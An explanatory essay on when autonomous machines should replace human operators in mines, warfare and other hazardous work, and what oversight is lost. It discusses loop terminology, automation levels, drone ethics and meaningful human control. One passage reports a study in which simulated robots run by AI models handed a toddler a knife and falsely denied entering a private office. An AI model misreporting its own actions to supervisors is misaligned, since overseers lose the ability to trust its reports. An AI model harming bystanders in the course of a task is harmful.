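# When autonomous systems should replace human operators in hazardous settings, and what is lost in oversight

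## What operators do in dangerous places, and how machines can take over

Autonomous systems are machines that can change their behaviour when conditions change, without human instruction. Engineers have built them for mines, nuclear plants, the deep sea, hospitals and battlefields. Much of their appeal is that they can do what Nahavandi (2017), in *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots*, calls the 4D tasks: dangerous, dirty, difficult and dull. Giving a dangerous job to a machine spares a person from doing it, but may also remove the person who would have noticed the job going wrong and stopped it. The debate over autonomous systems in hazardous settings is largely about when that loss is worth accepting.

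A mine shaft inspector rides down, looks at the rock and the steelwork, decides whether a crack is old or still growing, and fixes or marks whatever cannot wait. Her job description would probably cover this sensing, judging and acting, but it would probably leave out two other things she does. She notices things nobody sent her to look for, such as water in a place that was dry last month, and she can stop the work by halting the hoist or telling a crew to come up. She is the operator, meaning the person whose decisions direct the task while it is under way, and she works where rock can fall on her.

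The ASUMI research project, which Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, looked at sending a drone instead. There is no GPS underground and the drone can lose its signal, so the researchers concentrated on getting it to retrace its path and land when something fails. They also had to work through the hazards the drone brings into the mine. It can fly too close to a wall, hit equipment or, in the worst case, start a fire or an explosion.

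A drone's camera can do most of an operator's visual inspection, but it is less clear how well a drone can replace the operator in noticing unexpected problems. The inspection will catch a wet patch only if it falls within the frame and a person or software recognizes it as unusual, and it will miss a smell of gas unless an engineer anticipated the need for a sensor and fitted one.

### Exposure and decision

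Exposure means being physically where the hazard can cause harm. A person can be exposed without having authority over the task, or the reverse. An employer who brings in machines can therefore remove the operator's exposure, authority, or both.

| | A person decides | The machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator in the danger zone** | An inspector rides down a mine shaft and judges the rock by eye | A warship's crew stay aboard while an automatic gun picks out incoming missiles and fires |
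| **Operator somewhere else** | A pilot on a ship steers a robot arm on the seabed | Driverless trucks carry ore between loading and dumping points |

Moving down the table protects a person, while moving to the right hands a choice to the machine. The seabed arm is an old example of moving down only, since its pilot stays out of the water but still chooses what to grip. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people at a distance could search for, recover and handle objects under water, with varying amounts of help from a computer.

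The Phalanx naval gun operates with more autonomy but leaves sailors in as much danger from missiles as before. Nahavandi describes how, once the crew has switched it on, it searches for threats, evaluates them, tracks them and fires, with an abort button for the human supervisor. The navy presumably gains a faster response.

A driverless truck takes both steps at once, but each step needs its own justification. The danger of a rockfall is a reason to move the driver out of the truck, which is a move down the table. Safety engineers have a general argument for that move, the hierarchy of controls, which ranks removing a hazard above protecting people from it. The argument doesn't require a move to the right, which hands more control to the machine. That move needs a further reason, such as having too few people to steer every machine, a machine that does the job better, or a radio link that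 is too slow or unreliable for steering. The link is a problem underground because the rock that endangers the inspector also blocks the signal she would need to work from the surface.

Partial automation does not always reduce workers' exposure to danger. A robot may do the dangerous step while a worker still has to walk in to position it, feed it parts or free it when it jams. Whether exposure falls depends on the whole job, including tasks that nobody considered automating.

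### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers have loosely defined terms for the several levels of control between a pilot who steers every movement and a machine that nobody can reach.

In teleoperation, a person elsewhere makes the decisions and steers the machine. Robotic surgery worked this way when Cummings wrote *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014). The surgeon guided each instrument directly because it lacked the reliable sensors it would need to correct its own movements as an autopilot does.

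With a human in the loop, the machine does part of the work but cannot take the relevant action until a person approves it. Nahavandi's example is the Patriot anti-missile system, which can select a target under rules people set but does not engage until an operator confirms. With a human on the loop, the machine acts on its own while a person watches and can stop or override it, as with the Phalanx, which has an abort button. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene while the machine operates.

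Much of the difficulty with these definitions is deciding what counts as "the relevant action". A British training card for defence project teams, *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and computes how to hit it. A human is in the loop if the loop means the decision to launch, but not if it means the guidance to the target. So a government can keep a promise to have a human in the loop without telling people much of what they would want to know about the weapon.

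According to the card, human involvement can also change in the middle of an operation. Suppose a pilot at the surface flies the mine drone by hand past the machinery at the top of the shaft, which is remote operation. At the mouth of a side tunnel, the drone hovers until she approves the entry, so she is in the loop. It then follows the tunnel wall by itself, taking pictures, while she watches the video, ready to stop it, which puts her on the loop. When a bend in the tunnel cuts the signal, the drone turns round, retraces its path and lands. For those few minutes she is out of the loop, although nobody at the mining company chose to use an unsupervised robot. The drone's engineers decided months earlier how it would respond to a lost signal. They chose landing because a drone on the ground is close to a safe state, a condition in which it causes no further harm if left alone.

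"In the loop" therefore describes an operator's role in a particular action at a particular moment. The phrase can mislead when applied to a whole robot or mission, even if it is true.

### Levels and stages of automation

For a finer scale, engineers usually use the ten levels of automation from Sheridan and Verplank's work on undersea vehicles. The table below condenses the version in Cummings and adds a last column showing what happens when the operator does not respond.

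| Level | What the computer does | If the operator is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2–4 | Lists the options, or cuts them to a few, or suggests one | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then goes ahead | The action happens |
| 7–9 | Goes ahead, then reports always, or only on request, or only when its program selects | The action happens |
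| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The action happens |

At both level 5 and level 6, the computer proposes an action and the operator can reject it, but a level 5 machine waits for approval, while a level 6 machine acts unless the operator objects. The difference matters in dangerous places because operators often fail to respond, either because the link has dropped or because one person is watching six screens. If the signal is lost, a level 5 machine stops, while a level 6 machine goes ahead as if the operator had agreed.

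Stopping or waiting in place is not always safe when a machine loses its link to the operator. A truck that stops is probably fine, but a pump that stops may let a tunnel flood, and a drone that hovers in a shaft until somebody answers will eventually run out of battery and fall. The danger of a lost link therefore depends not only on the machine's level of autonomy but also on what it was doing and what will happen if it stops or waits.

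The ten levels form a single scale from all human to all machine, which real systems don't fit neatly. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Designers can choose a different level of automation for each, from fully manual to fully automatic.

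The degree of automation can differ between analysis, decision and action. Farrell and colleagues describe DAISY, a prototype for hospital emergency departments that applies rules written by clinicians to a patient's vital signs, symptoms and other details. It suggests possible diagnoses and tests, and the clinician makes the final judgement, so much of the analysis is automated but almost none of the decision. A human decision and an automated action together saved the airliner that ditched in the Hudson River in 2009. The captain chose to ditch, and the flight-control system calculated the best glide speed and adjusted the pitch, which Cummings notes is difficult for pilots to hold by hand.

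Separating the functions also shows that a person can keep a decision while losing much of the information behind it. If software sorts ten thousand pictures of a shaft and passes on twelve, the inspector still decides whether to close the shaft, but she can't spot a wet patch that appears only in the pictures the software left out.

Noticing the unexpected and stopping the work are missing from the inspector's job description, and they have no obvious place among the four functions either. Noticing is a kind of sensing, but of things nobody specified in advance. Stopping is a decision that can come at any point, including halfway through an action. This may be part of why the models do poorly outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another researcher, agree with him that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems,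 and that predictions often fail to match real-life observations. The levels and stages are still useful for describing what a machine does, but they are weak grounds for predicting how the person beside it will perform.

Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes an early way to divide work between a person and a machine. With their computer-aided robot arm, SUPERMAN, the operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine did the well-defined subtasks under supervision. Cummings similarly argues that automation does best at practised skills and fixed rules, where uncertainty is low and sensors are reliable, while people do best where they must use judgement in unfamiliar conditions. Driverless mine trucks do highly predictable work. They repeat their routes so exactly that they wear ruts in the road, and programmers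 have had to add some randomness so that vehicles with drivers can still use it.

If that is right, it creates a particular difficulty for hazardous work. A shaft is dangerous partly because nobody knows quite what the rock will do, and that uncertainty is a reason both to pull the inspector out and to value her judgement. Some hazards are more predictable. A sealed room full of radioactive material can be lethal even when every pipe is where the drawings show it, and there the case for a machine is much simpler.

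### What robots can do in 2026

The line between predictable and unpredictable work has moved since Cummings drew it. In 2014 she gave driving as an example of work that computer vision could not yet handle. By September 2026, *What work can robots do?*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, listed driving among the jobs most exposed to robots already on the market.

The same study gives the broadest estimate of what robots can do. They can perform about three-quarters of the physical tasks in the US economy, though mostly only in limited settings, and those tasks fill 34% of all working hours. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) explains in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* that the researchers distinguished between places laid out for robots, such as an assembly line, fairly orderly places, such as a warehouse, and unpredictable places, such as a road. A damaged reactor or a tunnel after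 a rockfall is surely closer to the road than to the assembly line, and often worse.

Anthropic finds robots cost-competitive with people for 0.3% of job tasks, and expects that share to take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices keep falling as they have. Welding shows why. A robot with a camera can weld, but 최 reports that also automating the work around the weld, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as a person. The 0.3% figure is probably too low for hazardous work, because it covers the whole economy, and an employer who sends people into a mine or a reactor building also pays for ventilation, shielding and rescue teams. How much this changes the comparison will vary a lot from site to site.

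Robots are better at reaching and inspecting a place than at doing physical work there. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed robots that act without human control and found that navigation, including the inspection of infrastructure in remote places, was already in commercial use and highly reliable. Most handling and assembly was still in the laboratory. The main exception was warehouse picking, which was over 99% reliable according to roboticists they interviewed. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but a robot that can work 20 hours a day makes up some of the difference. Unfamiliar conditions were a bigger obstacle. Few demonstrations showed a robot coping with objects or surroundings it had not trained on, and these are most of what a robot will encounter in a collapsed tunnel.

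That assessment dates from February, and the field has advanced since. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) cites work in which Astra, a general-purpose AI model, beat the best specialised robot models at handling objects. Fine control remains a weak point. In Anthropic's Project Fetch, which tests how well Claude models can work with a robot, recent models still struggled to move a beach ball precisely.

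Bhamidipaty and colleagues put five Claude models through six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions but often misread their surroundings when controlling the robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the tests to provoke failures, so these are not the rates to expect in real use. The denials are still the more worrying result for remote supervision, because a supervisor who cannot see the site may have little to go on except the machine's own report.

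### Three positions

Nobody in this debate wants people to stay in danger for its own sake. The disagreement is over what should replace them.

One position is that operators should leave the danger zone wherever a machine can do the work, even if the machine must also make some of their decisions. Another is that people should leave the danger zone but keep command, with a human at a safe distance who approves important actions or can stop them. A third is that a distant human will too often be late, overloaded or cut off, so engineers should build machines that stay safe when nobody intervenes.

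## The case for removing operators from danger

The argument for taking people out of dangerous places begins with routine workplace safety. *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists five ways for employers to deal with a hazard, in the order they should try them. The last column below applies each one to the mine shaft.

| Control | What the employer does | In the mine shaft |
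|---|---|---|
| 1. Elimination | Removes the hazard at its source | Fills in a shaft the mine no longer needs |
| 2. Substitution | Replaces the source of the hazard with something safer | Moves the hoist to a shaft in sounder rock |
| 3. Engineering controls | Keeps the hazard from reaching the worker | Puts a steel roof on the inspection cage |
| 4. Administrative controls | Changes how people work | Limits how long each inspector spends below |
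| 5. Protective equipment | Gives the worker something to wear | Issues a hard hat |

The order largely reflects how much each control depends on people doing the right thing. The first three reduce exposure without much human action. If nobody has to enter a shaft to inspect it, for example, a falling rock can't injure an inspector, even one who would have forgotten a hard hat. Hard hats and respirators work only when workers use them correctly and consistently, and supervisors have to keep training people and checking and replacing the equipment.

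A drone doesn't fit neatly into one level. The rock still falls, so the mine has not eliminated the hazard. The drone is closest to an engineering control, since it keeps the inspector at a distance that works like a barrier. But it also takes her place and brings its own hazards, including the fire or explosion that worried the ASUMI researchers. CDC's advice on substitution, to compare the new risks with the old ones before making the change, seems right here too.

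The hierarchy of controls covers the worker's own safety but not the protection she gives other people. An inspector who smells gas and evacuates the shaft is a safety control. She ranks low in the hierarchy because she depends on human attention, but she may be the only control the mine has. The hierarchy therefore supports a strong presumption in favour of removing her from danger, but it doesn't establish how much oversight is worth giving up to do so.

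### The principle of unnecessary risk

Military ethics has a similar presumption. In *Moral Predators* (2010), the philosopher Bradley Strawser, who had served in the US Air Force, defended armed drones with what he called the principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn quotes in full in *Killing from a Safe Distance* (2022). The principle is that someone who orders another person to accomplish a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that is just, leaves the world no worse and does not endanger the subordinate's life, unless the danger helps achieve the goal in a way that no safer means could.

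Jenkins (2014), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, breaks Strawser's argument into three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a goal is morally justified, commanders must minimize the risk to their soldiers, as long as they sacrifice no greater value by doing so.
2. Sending a drone instead of conventional forces usually reduces that risk.
3. Sending a drone usually sacrifices no greater value.
4. So commanders sometimes have an obligation to send the drone.

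The first premise is hard to deny. Jenkins argues that a police department with a bomb-disposal robot would be wrong to send a person to defuse the bomb. The second premise is nearly as hard to deny if the risk is death. Critics reply that flying a drone has psychological effects, and Olsthoorn agrees that drone pilots can suffer post-traumatic stress. Jenkins answers that soldiers sent into combat would surely suffer more.

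Most of the dispute is about the third premise, where the words "other things being equal" matter. Strawser held that a military must use drones if it can do so "without a significant loss of capability". If the drone would miss something a pilot in the cockpit would see, other things are not equal, and the commander has to weigh the pilot's safety against what the drone would miss. The principle still shifts the burden of proof to anyone who wants to keep the inspector in the shaft. They have to name something useful she does there that no safer arrangement could do.

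Strawser's principle makes an exception for risks that bring a benefit no safer method offers, but it leaves open how large that benefit must be. Olsthoorn opens with the Kaiten, a Japanese torpedo of the Second World War with a pilot inside who had no chance of survival. The navy gained a little accuracy. If a country with a just cause had built the same weapon, the exception, read literally, would cover it, because no safer torpedo was as accurate. Strawser would presumably say that such a weapon violates the demands of justice, but a usable version of the principle still needs some way to compare the benefit with the risk.

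### From remote control to autonomy

Strawser defended only remotely piloted aircraft. He told UConn Today in *Zeroing in on Drones* that autonomous ones frightened him: "You need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible." According to The Other Side of History's *Review of Strawser’s "Moral Predators"* (2024), he recommended that Western countries keep using drones but ban autonomous weapons.

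Governments have since taken a position somewhat like his, though without a ban. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, have affirmed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. US policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

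It is less clear that the principle of unnecessary risk supports treating remote control and autonomy differently. The principle compares ways of doing a job by the danger to the person who does it. A drone pilot in Nevada is already about as safe as other office workers, so replacing her with software would hardly reduce her risk of death. Where remote control works well, the principle therefore gives no reason either to move to autonomy or to stop at remote control. Strawser stopped at remote control for a separate reason. He held that a responsible person must take part in a decision to kill, and he thought this reason strong enough to override the principle.

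Without a radio link, the principle does favour autonomy. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that military systems may have to act where they cannot communicate, and a mine drone can lose its signal at the first bend. The choice is then between sending a person and sending a machine that makes its own decisions, and the reason for preferring a drone to a piloted aircraft also favours the machine. Strawser can still object to an autonomous weapon on the ground that killing requires a responsible human, but that objection has little force against a machine that photographs rock.

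In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), the philosopher Erich Riesen argues that a state should also spare its soldiers unnecessary psychological and moral risk, where moral risk means the risk of becoming guilty of a wrongful death. This broader principle gives a reason to replace even the pilot in Nevada, who may be safe from enemy fire but still makes life-and-death decisions and has to live with them.

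Riesen imagines two ways of deciding on a strike that will kill three civilians along with three high-level targets. Either one commander decides, or a panel of eleven people votes. He prefers the panel even if it is no more likely to decide correctly, because each member would bear less guilt for a mistake. He suggests that guilt is like pain, in that a hundred people feeling one unit each is better than one person feeling a hundred. Autonomous weapons would spread guilt in a similar way, among designers, testers, regulators and commanders.

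The psychological half of this argument is more convincing than the moral half. Sharing the guilt does nothing for the victims, and people who carry only a small share of the blame may take less care. Riesen accepts that this could happen with drone pilots but replies that it cannot change how an autonomous weapon behaves. That is true once the weapon is in the field, but people decide beforehand how much testing it gets and how many mistakes are acceptable, and they could become careless too. Riesen also requires that an autonomous weapon first follow the laws of war as reliably as an average human-controlled system, so he isn't proposing to sacrifice civilians to spare soldiers distress.

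### A fair redistribution of risk

Robert Sparrow had argued that autonomous weapons are wrong because nobody could fairly be held responsible for their unjust killings. Partly in reply, Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, argue that the more important question is whether the weapons redistribute risk in a way that is fair to civilians.

Suppose country B sends autonomous weapons in place of its soldiers to fight in country A. B's soldiers are now safe, but the weapons may mistake A's civilians for soldiers and kill them. B seems to have protected its soldiers by endangering civilians who did not agree to the risk and, at first sight, gain nothing from it.

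Simpson and Müller explain what would make such a trade unfair by adapting an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so about 40 will die if the government does nothing. It could adopt one of these policies:

| Policy | What happens to each person's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | Falls to 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
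| F | Falls to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, but rises to 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | Falls to zero for half the people and to 1 in 1 million for the other half | 10 |
| H | Falls to 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die so that the rest can be safer. Lenman holds that anyone who imposes a risk must take reasonable precautions for each person affected and be able to justify the result to each of them. The million could fairly reject F. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer than before, so nobody has the same complaint. If H were available, it would be fairer than G because it saves as many people and shares the benefit equally.

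Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can be like G. For A's civilians, the right comparison is with a war fought entirely by humans, who also kill civilians by mistake. If a civilian's risk of unjust death is lower when the force includes autonomous weapons, A's civilians gain too, even if B's soldiers gain more. Similarly, a dam exposes villagers in a valley that floods to the new danger of its collapse, but they are better off as long as their overall risk of drowning falls.

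Their test requires r2 to be lower than r1 and as low as the technology allows, so a military can't settle for a small improvement when a larger one is feasible. They don't require perfection, because no engineer can build a bridge that will never fail. They also point out that some products can only be judged over many uses. One patient who hallucinates after taking the malaria drug Mefloquine does not show that the drug is unacceptable. By the same reasoning, one wrongful death would not show that an autonomous weapon fails the test, and regulators would need error rates to judge it.

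Simpson and Müller reject the view that an army may increase the danger to enemy civilians to protect its own soldiers. On their account, a weapon that increases this danger is impermissible, however many soldiers it would save.

The test is easy to pass in some settings. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* describes unmanned fighters in airspace closed to civilian traffic, where there are no civilians to hit as long as the closure holds. Simpson and Müller add fighting under water, in space and in nearly uninhabited land. They also thought weapons might soon distinguish tanks and artillery from ordinary vehicles by their heat and shape, though they expected the enemy to respond with camouflage and human shields. They leave open whether r2 would usually be lower, which they call a deep and difficult question.

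### Risk moved to bystanders

Past wars give some reason to doubt that armies will apply such a test. The sociologist Martin Shaw, whom Olsthoorn discusses, argues that Western militaries protect their own troops by transferring risk to local people. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO bombing killed about 500 civilians, while NATO lost nobody. The military ethicist Martin Cook observed that flying lower would have made the bombing more precise but put the crews in more danger.

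Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* that soldiers must not only mean civilians no harm but also take care to avoid killing them, even if this requires accepting some danger to themselves. By this standard, removing all risk from one side looks suspicious.

Drones weaken the objection because they partly remove the trade-off that Cook described. A drone can fly low and slowly without risking a crew, which gives its operators a better view. Olsthoorn argues that sending a piloted aircraft instead might endanger both the crew and the people below just to prove the crew's courage. If accepting danger is valuable because it protects civilians, that reason no longer applies when a safer method protects them better.

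But the method has to be safer than the right alternative. In *Just War Contra Drone Warfare*, Hall takes up the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou's argument that defenders of drones compare them with mass bombing because the comparison is flattering. A Predator drone's Hellfire missile kills people within about 15 metres. A grenade kills within about 3 metres, but somebody has to get close enough to throw it. A drone strike looks much less precise than a grenade, and part of the missile's benefit is the safety of the side using it.

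Precise equipment does not guarantee careful use. Van der Linden (2016), in *Arguments against Drone Warfare*, estimates that civilians made up around 22% of those killed by US drones in Pakistan in 2009 and 4% or less in 2013. He infers that due care was missing at first. The underlying counts are uncertain, and the range for 2009 alone is 14% to 45%, but such a large fall suggests that the rules for choosing targets matter at least as much as the aircraft.

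Operating from a distance can also bring danger to new places. The Other Side of History points out that drone pilots are legitimate military targets, so those who work in the United States create targets inside their own country.

### Readier use of force

Economists use the term moral hazard for the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the consequences, and the same worry applies to war. McMahan (2012), in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, explains why remote weapons attract democratic leaders in particular. Voters don't want to die, or lose their children, for aims that may not be worth it, which normally restrains a government that wants to fight. Weapons that don't put voters' children in danger weaken this restraint.

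NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya needed no troops on the ground, and Van der Linden argues that this helped President Obama announce it without first seeking approval from Congress. In *The New Way of War*, Gross (2016) counts ten US drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2007, 36 in 2008, 54 in 2009 and 122 in 2010.

Those numbers are consistent with the objection but don't prove it. The United States was also expanding its drone fleet, from ten Predators in 2001 to over 180 by 2007, and fighting a war in neighboring Afghanistan. After 2010 the strikes fell to 73, 48 and then 27 a year, though the crews were presumably just as safe. Safety may have made strikes easier to order, but other factors clearly affected their number.

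Defenders of drones have two main replies. Jenkins argues that being readier to use force is sometimes good, since a government that could have intervened in Rwanda in 1994 at little risk to its own troops might have prevented the genocide. Riesen argues that the objection applies to any technology that makes fighting safer, so anyone who opposes autonomous weapons on this ground needs evidence that they differ from earlier weapons. Simpson and Müller call the objection serious and leave it unresolved.

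It is also a problem for their own test, because comparing r1 and r2 assumes that the war would have happened anyway. If a government would not have sent soldiers, the alternative to the machine is no attack. Olsthoorn makes the same point about drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, which might kill fewer civilians than piloted aircraft would but kill more than not attacking.

Moral hazard can arise in mines too. A company that no longer has to send drivers under unstable rock may start digging where it would once have stopped. The extra digging at least produces ore, and with nobody underground it may harm no one. But new tunnels beneath a town could endanger its residents, who would then have the same complaint as civilians in a war that would not have been fought without drones.

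### Volunteers who accept danger

Many people in dangerous jobs chose them. Some writers think a soldier's honour depends partly on being willing to take risks, and to them killing from complete safety seems cowardly. Olsthoorn finds this view more common outside the military than inside it. He quotes US admiral Gary Roughead, who said he never wanted to see a sailor or marine in a fair fight. Olsthoorn thinks restraint in using violence defines a good soldier better than physical courage does.

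Consent is a more serious objection than honour, because an employer may seem to do no wrong by letting a mine rescuer go in if she understands the danger and wants to go. But Strawser's principle places the duty on the person who gives the order. If a robot could do the job equally well, her employer would have no good reason to send her, however willing she was. Some volunteers also have few other ways to earn a living.

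A mine rescuer's consent matters when removing her puts somebody else in danger. She agreed to the risk, was trained for it and is paid for it, while a family living above the mine never agreed to it. Moving a given risk from her to the family makes things worse, even if the expected number of deaths stays the same. Consent is therefore a poor reason to keep people in danger when a machine would make everyone safer, but it is a reason to be careful about shifting an operator's risk onto other people.

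### A break-even formula

These arguments leave the size of the exchange to be worked out. Counting only deaths, autonomy beats having a person present when

**R > N × c × L**

Replacing an operator with a machine saves lives overall when R > NcL. Here R is the number of operator deaths avoided, N is the number of machine errors, c is the share of those errors that a person on site would catch, and L is the average number of deaths from each uncaught error. The product NcL is the number of deaths the operator would have prevented by staying.

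In an invented example covering 10,000 shifts, working on site kills 2 operators and the machine makes 20 errors. A person on site would catch 80% of those errors, and each uncaught error kills 0.1 people on average. Removing the person therefore causes 20 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 1.6 deaths, fewer than the 2 it prevents, so autonomy is the better choice. If each uncaught error kills 0.2 people, removing the person causes 3.2 deaths and the person should stay. The break-even point is 0.125 deaths per uncaught error, or one death for every eight.

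Remote operation is a third option. Suppose a distant operator catches half the errors.

| Arrangement | Operator deaths | Deaths from uncaught errors (L = 0.1) | Total at L = 0.1 | Total at L = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on site | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Remote operation | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The table uses the same error frequency for all three arrangements, but the real frequencies probably differ. A person on site makes mistakes of her own, and a remote operator may misjudge what a camera shows her. At L = 0.1, autonomy is no longer better than a person on site if the machine makes more than 24 errors, only a fifth more than the 20 assumed.

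The result also depends on how much danger the machine removes. If workers still have to free it when it jams, and this leaves them with a quarter of their old risk, R falls from 2 to 1.5. That is below 1.6, so autonomy now results in more deaths, 2.5 compared with 2.4. Using the machine more can also cancel the benefit. Autonomy saves 0.4 lives per 10,000 shifts in the original example, but a company that responds by running more than 20% more shifts will cause more deaths in total than before.

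Autonomy can reduce total deaths but distribute the risk unfairly. If everyone killed by an uncaught error is a bystander, autonomy raises bystander deaths from 0.4 to 2.0 while it saves the operators. This matches policy F and fails Simpson and Müller's test, even though fewer people die. To pass, the autonomous machine would have to make fewer than 4 errors in 10,000 shifts instead of 20. Remote operation also fails, with 1.0 bystander deaths, unless it brings the errors below 8. The objection is weaker where errors endanger the same workers whom the machine otherwise keeps out of danger, since each of them may still be safer overall.

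R is usually the easiest of the four numbers to find, because employers in industries such as mining record deaths and injuries. The share of errors that people catch is much harder to measure, because when an inspector notices a wet patch and has a pipe fixed, there may be no accident to record. An employer who relies on accident records will therefore tend to see the danger to operators clearly but underestimate what they prevent. L is also hard to estimate, because most errors may be harmless while one floods the mine, so an average drawn from a few quiet years can be far too low.

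Remote operation does best in the table because it removes the operator's exposure and keeps some of her ability to catch errors. On these assumptions, it does better than autonomy if the remote operator catches any errors, and at L = 0.1 it does better than a person on site even if she catches none. At L = 0.2, she has to catch at least 30% of errors to match a person on site, which she can't do if the link is down when the errors happen.

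## The case for keeping a person in command

Supporters of human command want to keep the advantages remote operation had in the break-even example. They agree that nobody should have to stand under loose rock to judge whether it is safe, but they want the inspector to keep her authority when she moves to the surface.

Supporters of keeping a person in command make two main arguments. The first is that people can handle situations the designers did not foresee. The second is that some decisions are so grave that a person should understand them and answer for them. Better technology could weaken the first argument but not the second, because even a machine that handled every unforeseen situation could not take the blame for a death.

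### Situations nobody designed for

Engineers can test a machine only against problems they think of, and some hazardous places also change the machine after testing. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) gives the example of the nuclear glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which people handle radioactive material through thick gloves. Using a robot instead spares workers the risk of a pierced glove. But radiation gradually damages the robot, so one that passed its tests when new may perform worse later. Its errors can prolong the job, keeping people near the hazard longer, or ruin equipment that then becomes radioactive waste.

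The 2009 ditching in the Hudson River is a popular example of people coping with the unforeseen. Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* attributes the outcome to decades of work on cockpit design, simulator training and crew teamwork, as well as to the pilots' skill. But the example is better evidence for human judgement than for remote command, because both pilots were aboard when birds disabled the engines. A remote pilot would have had only the information sent over the radio link.

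People who run robots in space have to rely on such links. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five professionals from different aerospace companies. The interviewees expected people to keep setting the goals and to take over after unforeseen failures. One thought humans would always be needed because they can sometimes understand a situation more fully than a computer. But some interviewees trusted operators less than software. One did not want people "grabbing the stick and going haywire" and burning all the propellant. Another's company let people abort its robot's operations, mainly to increase trust in the system, even though an abort at the wrong moment could make things more dangerous.

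### Meaningful human control

The second argument depends on what makes a person responsible for a decision. In the debate over autonomous weapons, a common proposal was simply to keep an operator "in the kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to an attack. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that critics found this requirement too weak because the operator may know little about the situation, have only moments to decide, and tend to accept whatever the machine proposes. Critics therefore asked for "meaningful" control, and philosophers tried to define the term.

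The most influential answer comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that a person is responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is truly her own. Someone with severe agoraphobia, for example, may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to act on it, and so is excused for not helping. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory to whole systems of people and machines, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

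**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. A correct result is not enough, because the system must also be one that would have behaved differently if the facts or the reasons had been different. For example, software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies classified new pictures correctly, but it was detecting the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon that recognized enemy vehicles by a similarly accidental cue could perform well for months and then attack an ambulance.

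**Tracing** requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. She does not have to be at the controls when the harm happens. For example, a drunk driver may be in no state to make decisions when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink before driving.

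Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon that fails the tracing condition because no one person both understands it and feels responsible for its use. Its programmers know its limits well but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. This leaves a responsibility gap, even though nobody intends any misuse. The weapon would presumably still fail the condition if a commander approved every attack.

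Their example of a system that can pass is a driverless vehicle that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. If road builders give it a separate lane that keeps them out, it doesn't need to respond to reasons that only arise around them. Someone must still understand the vehicle's limits and accept responsibility for it. A mine haul road closed to people on foot seems similar.

This account gives the second position only limited support, because it doesn't require anyone to watch the vehicle in its lane. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that control can extend across time and distance, so a person need not decide on each attack shortly before it happens. But they thought the weapons of 2018 would fail if left to start attacks unsupervised in places as disorderly as a modern battlefield. The need for ownership is therefore a reason to have a live supervisor mainly where nobody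 can keep unexpected events out of the operating area.

Meaningful human control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions and is clearly responsible for the attack.

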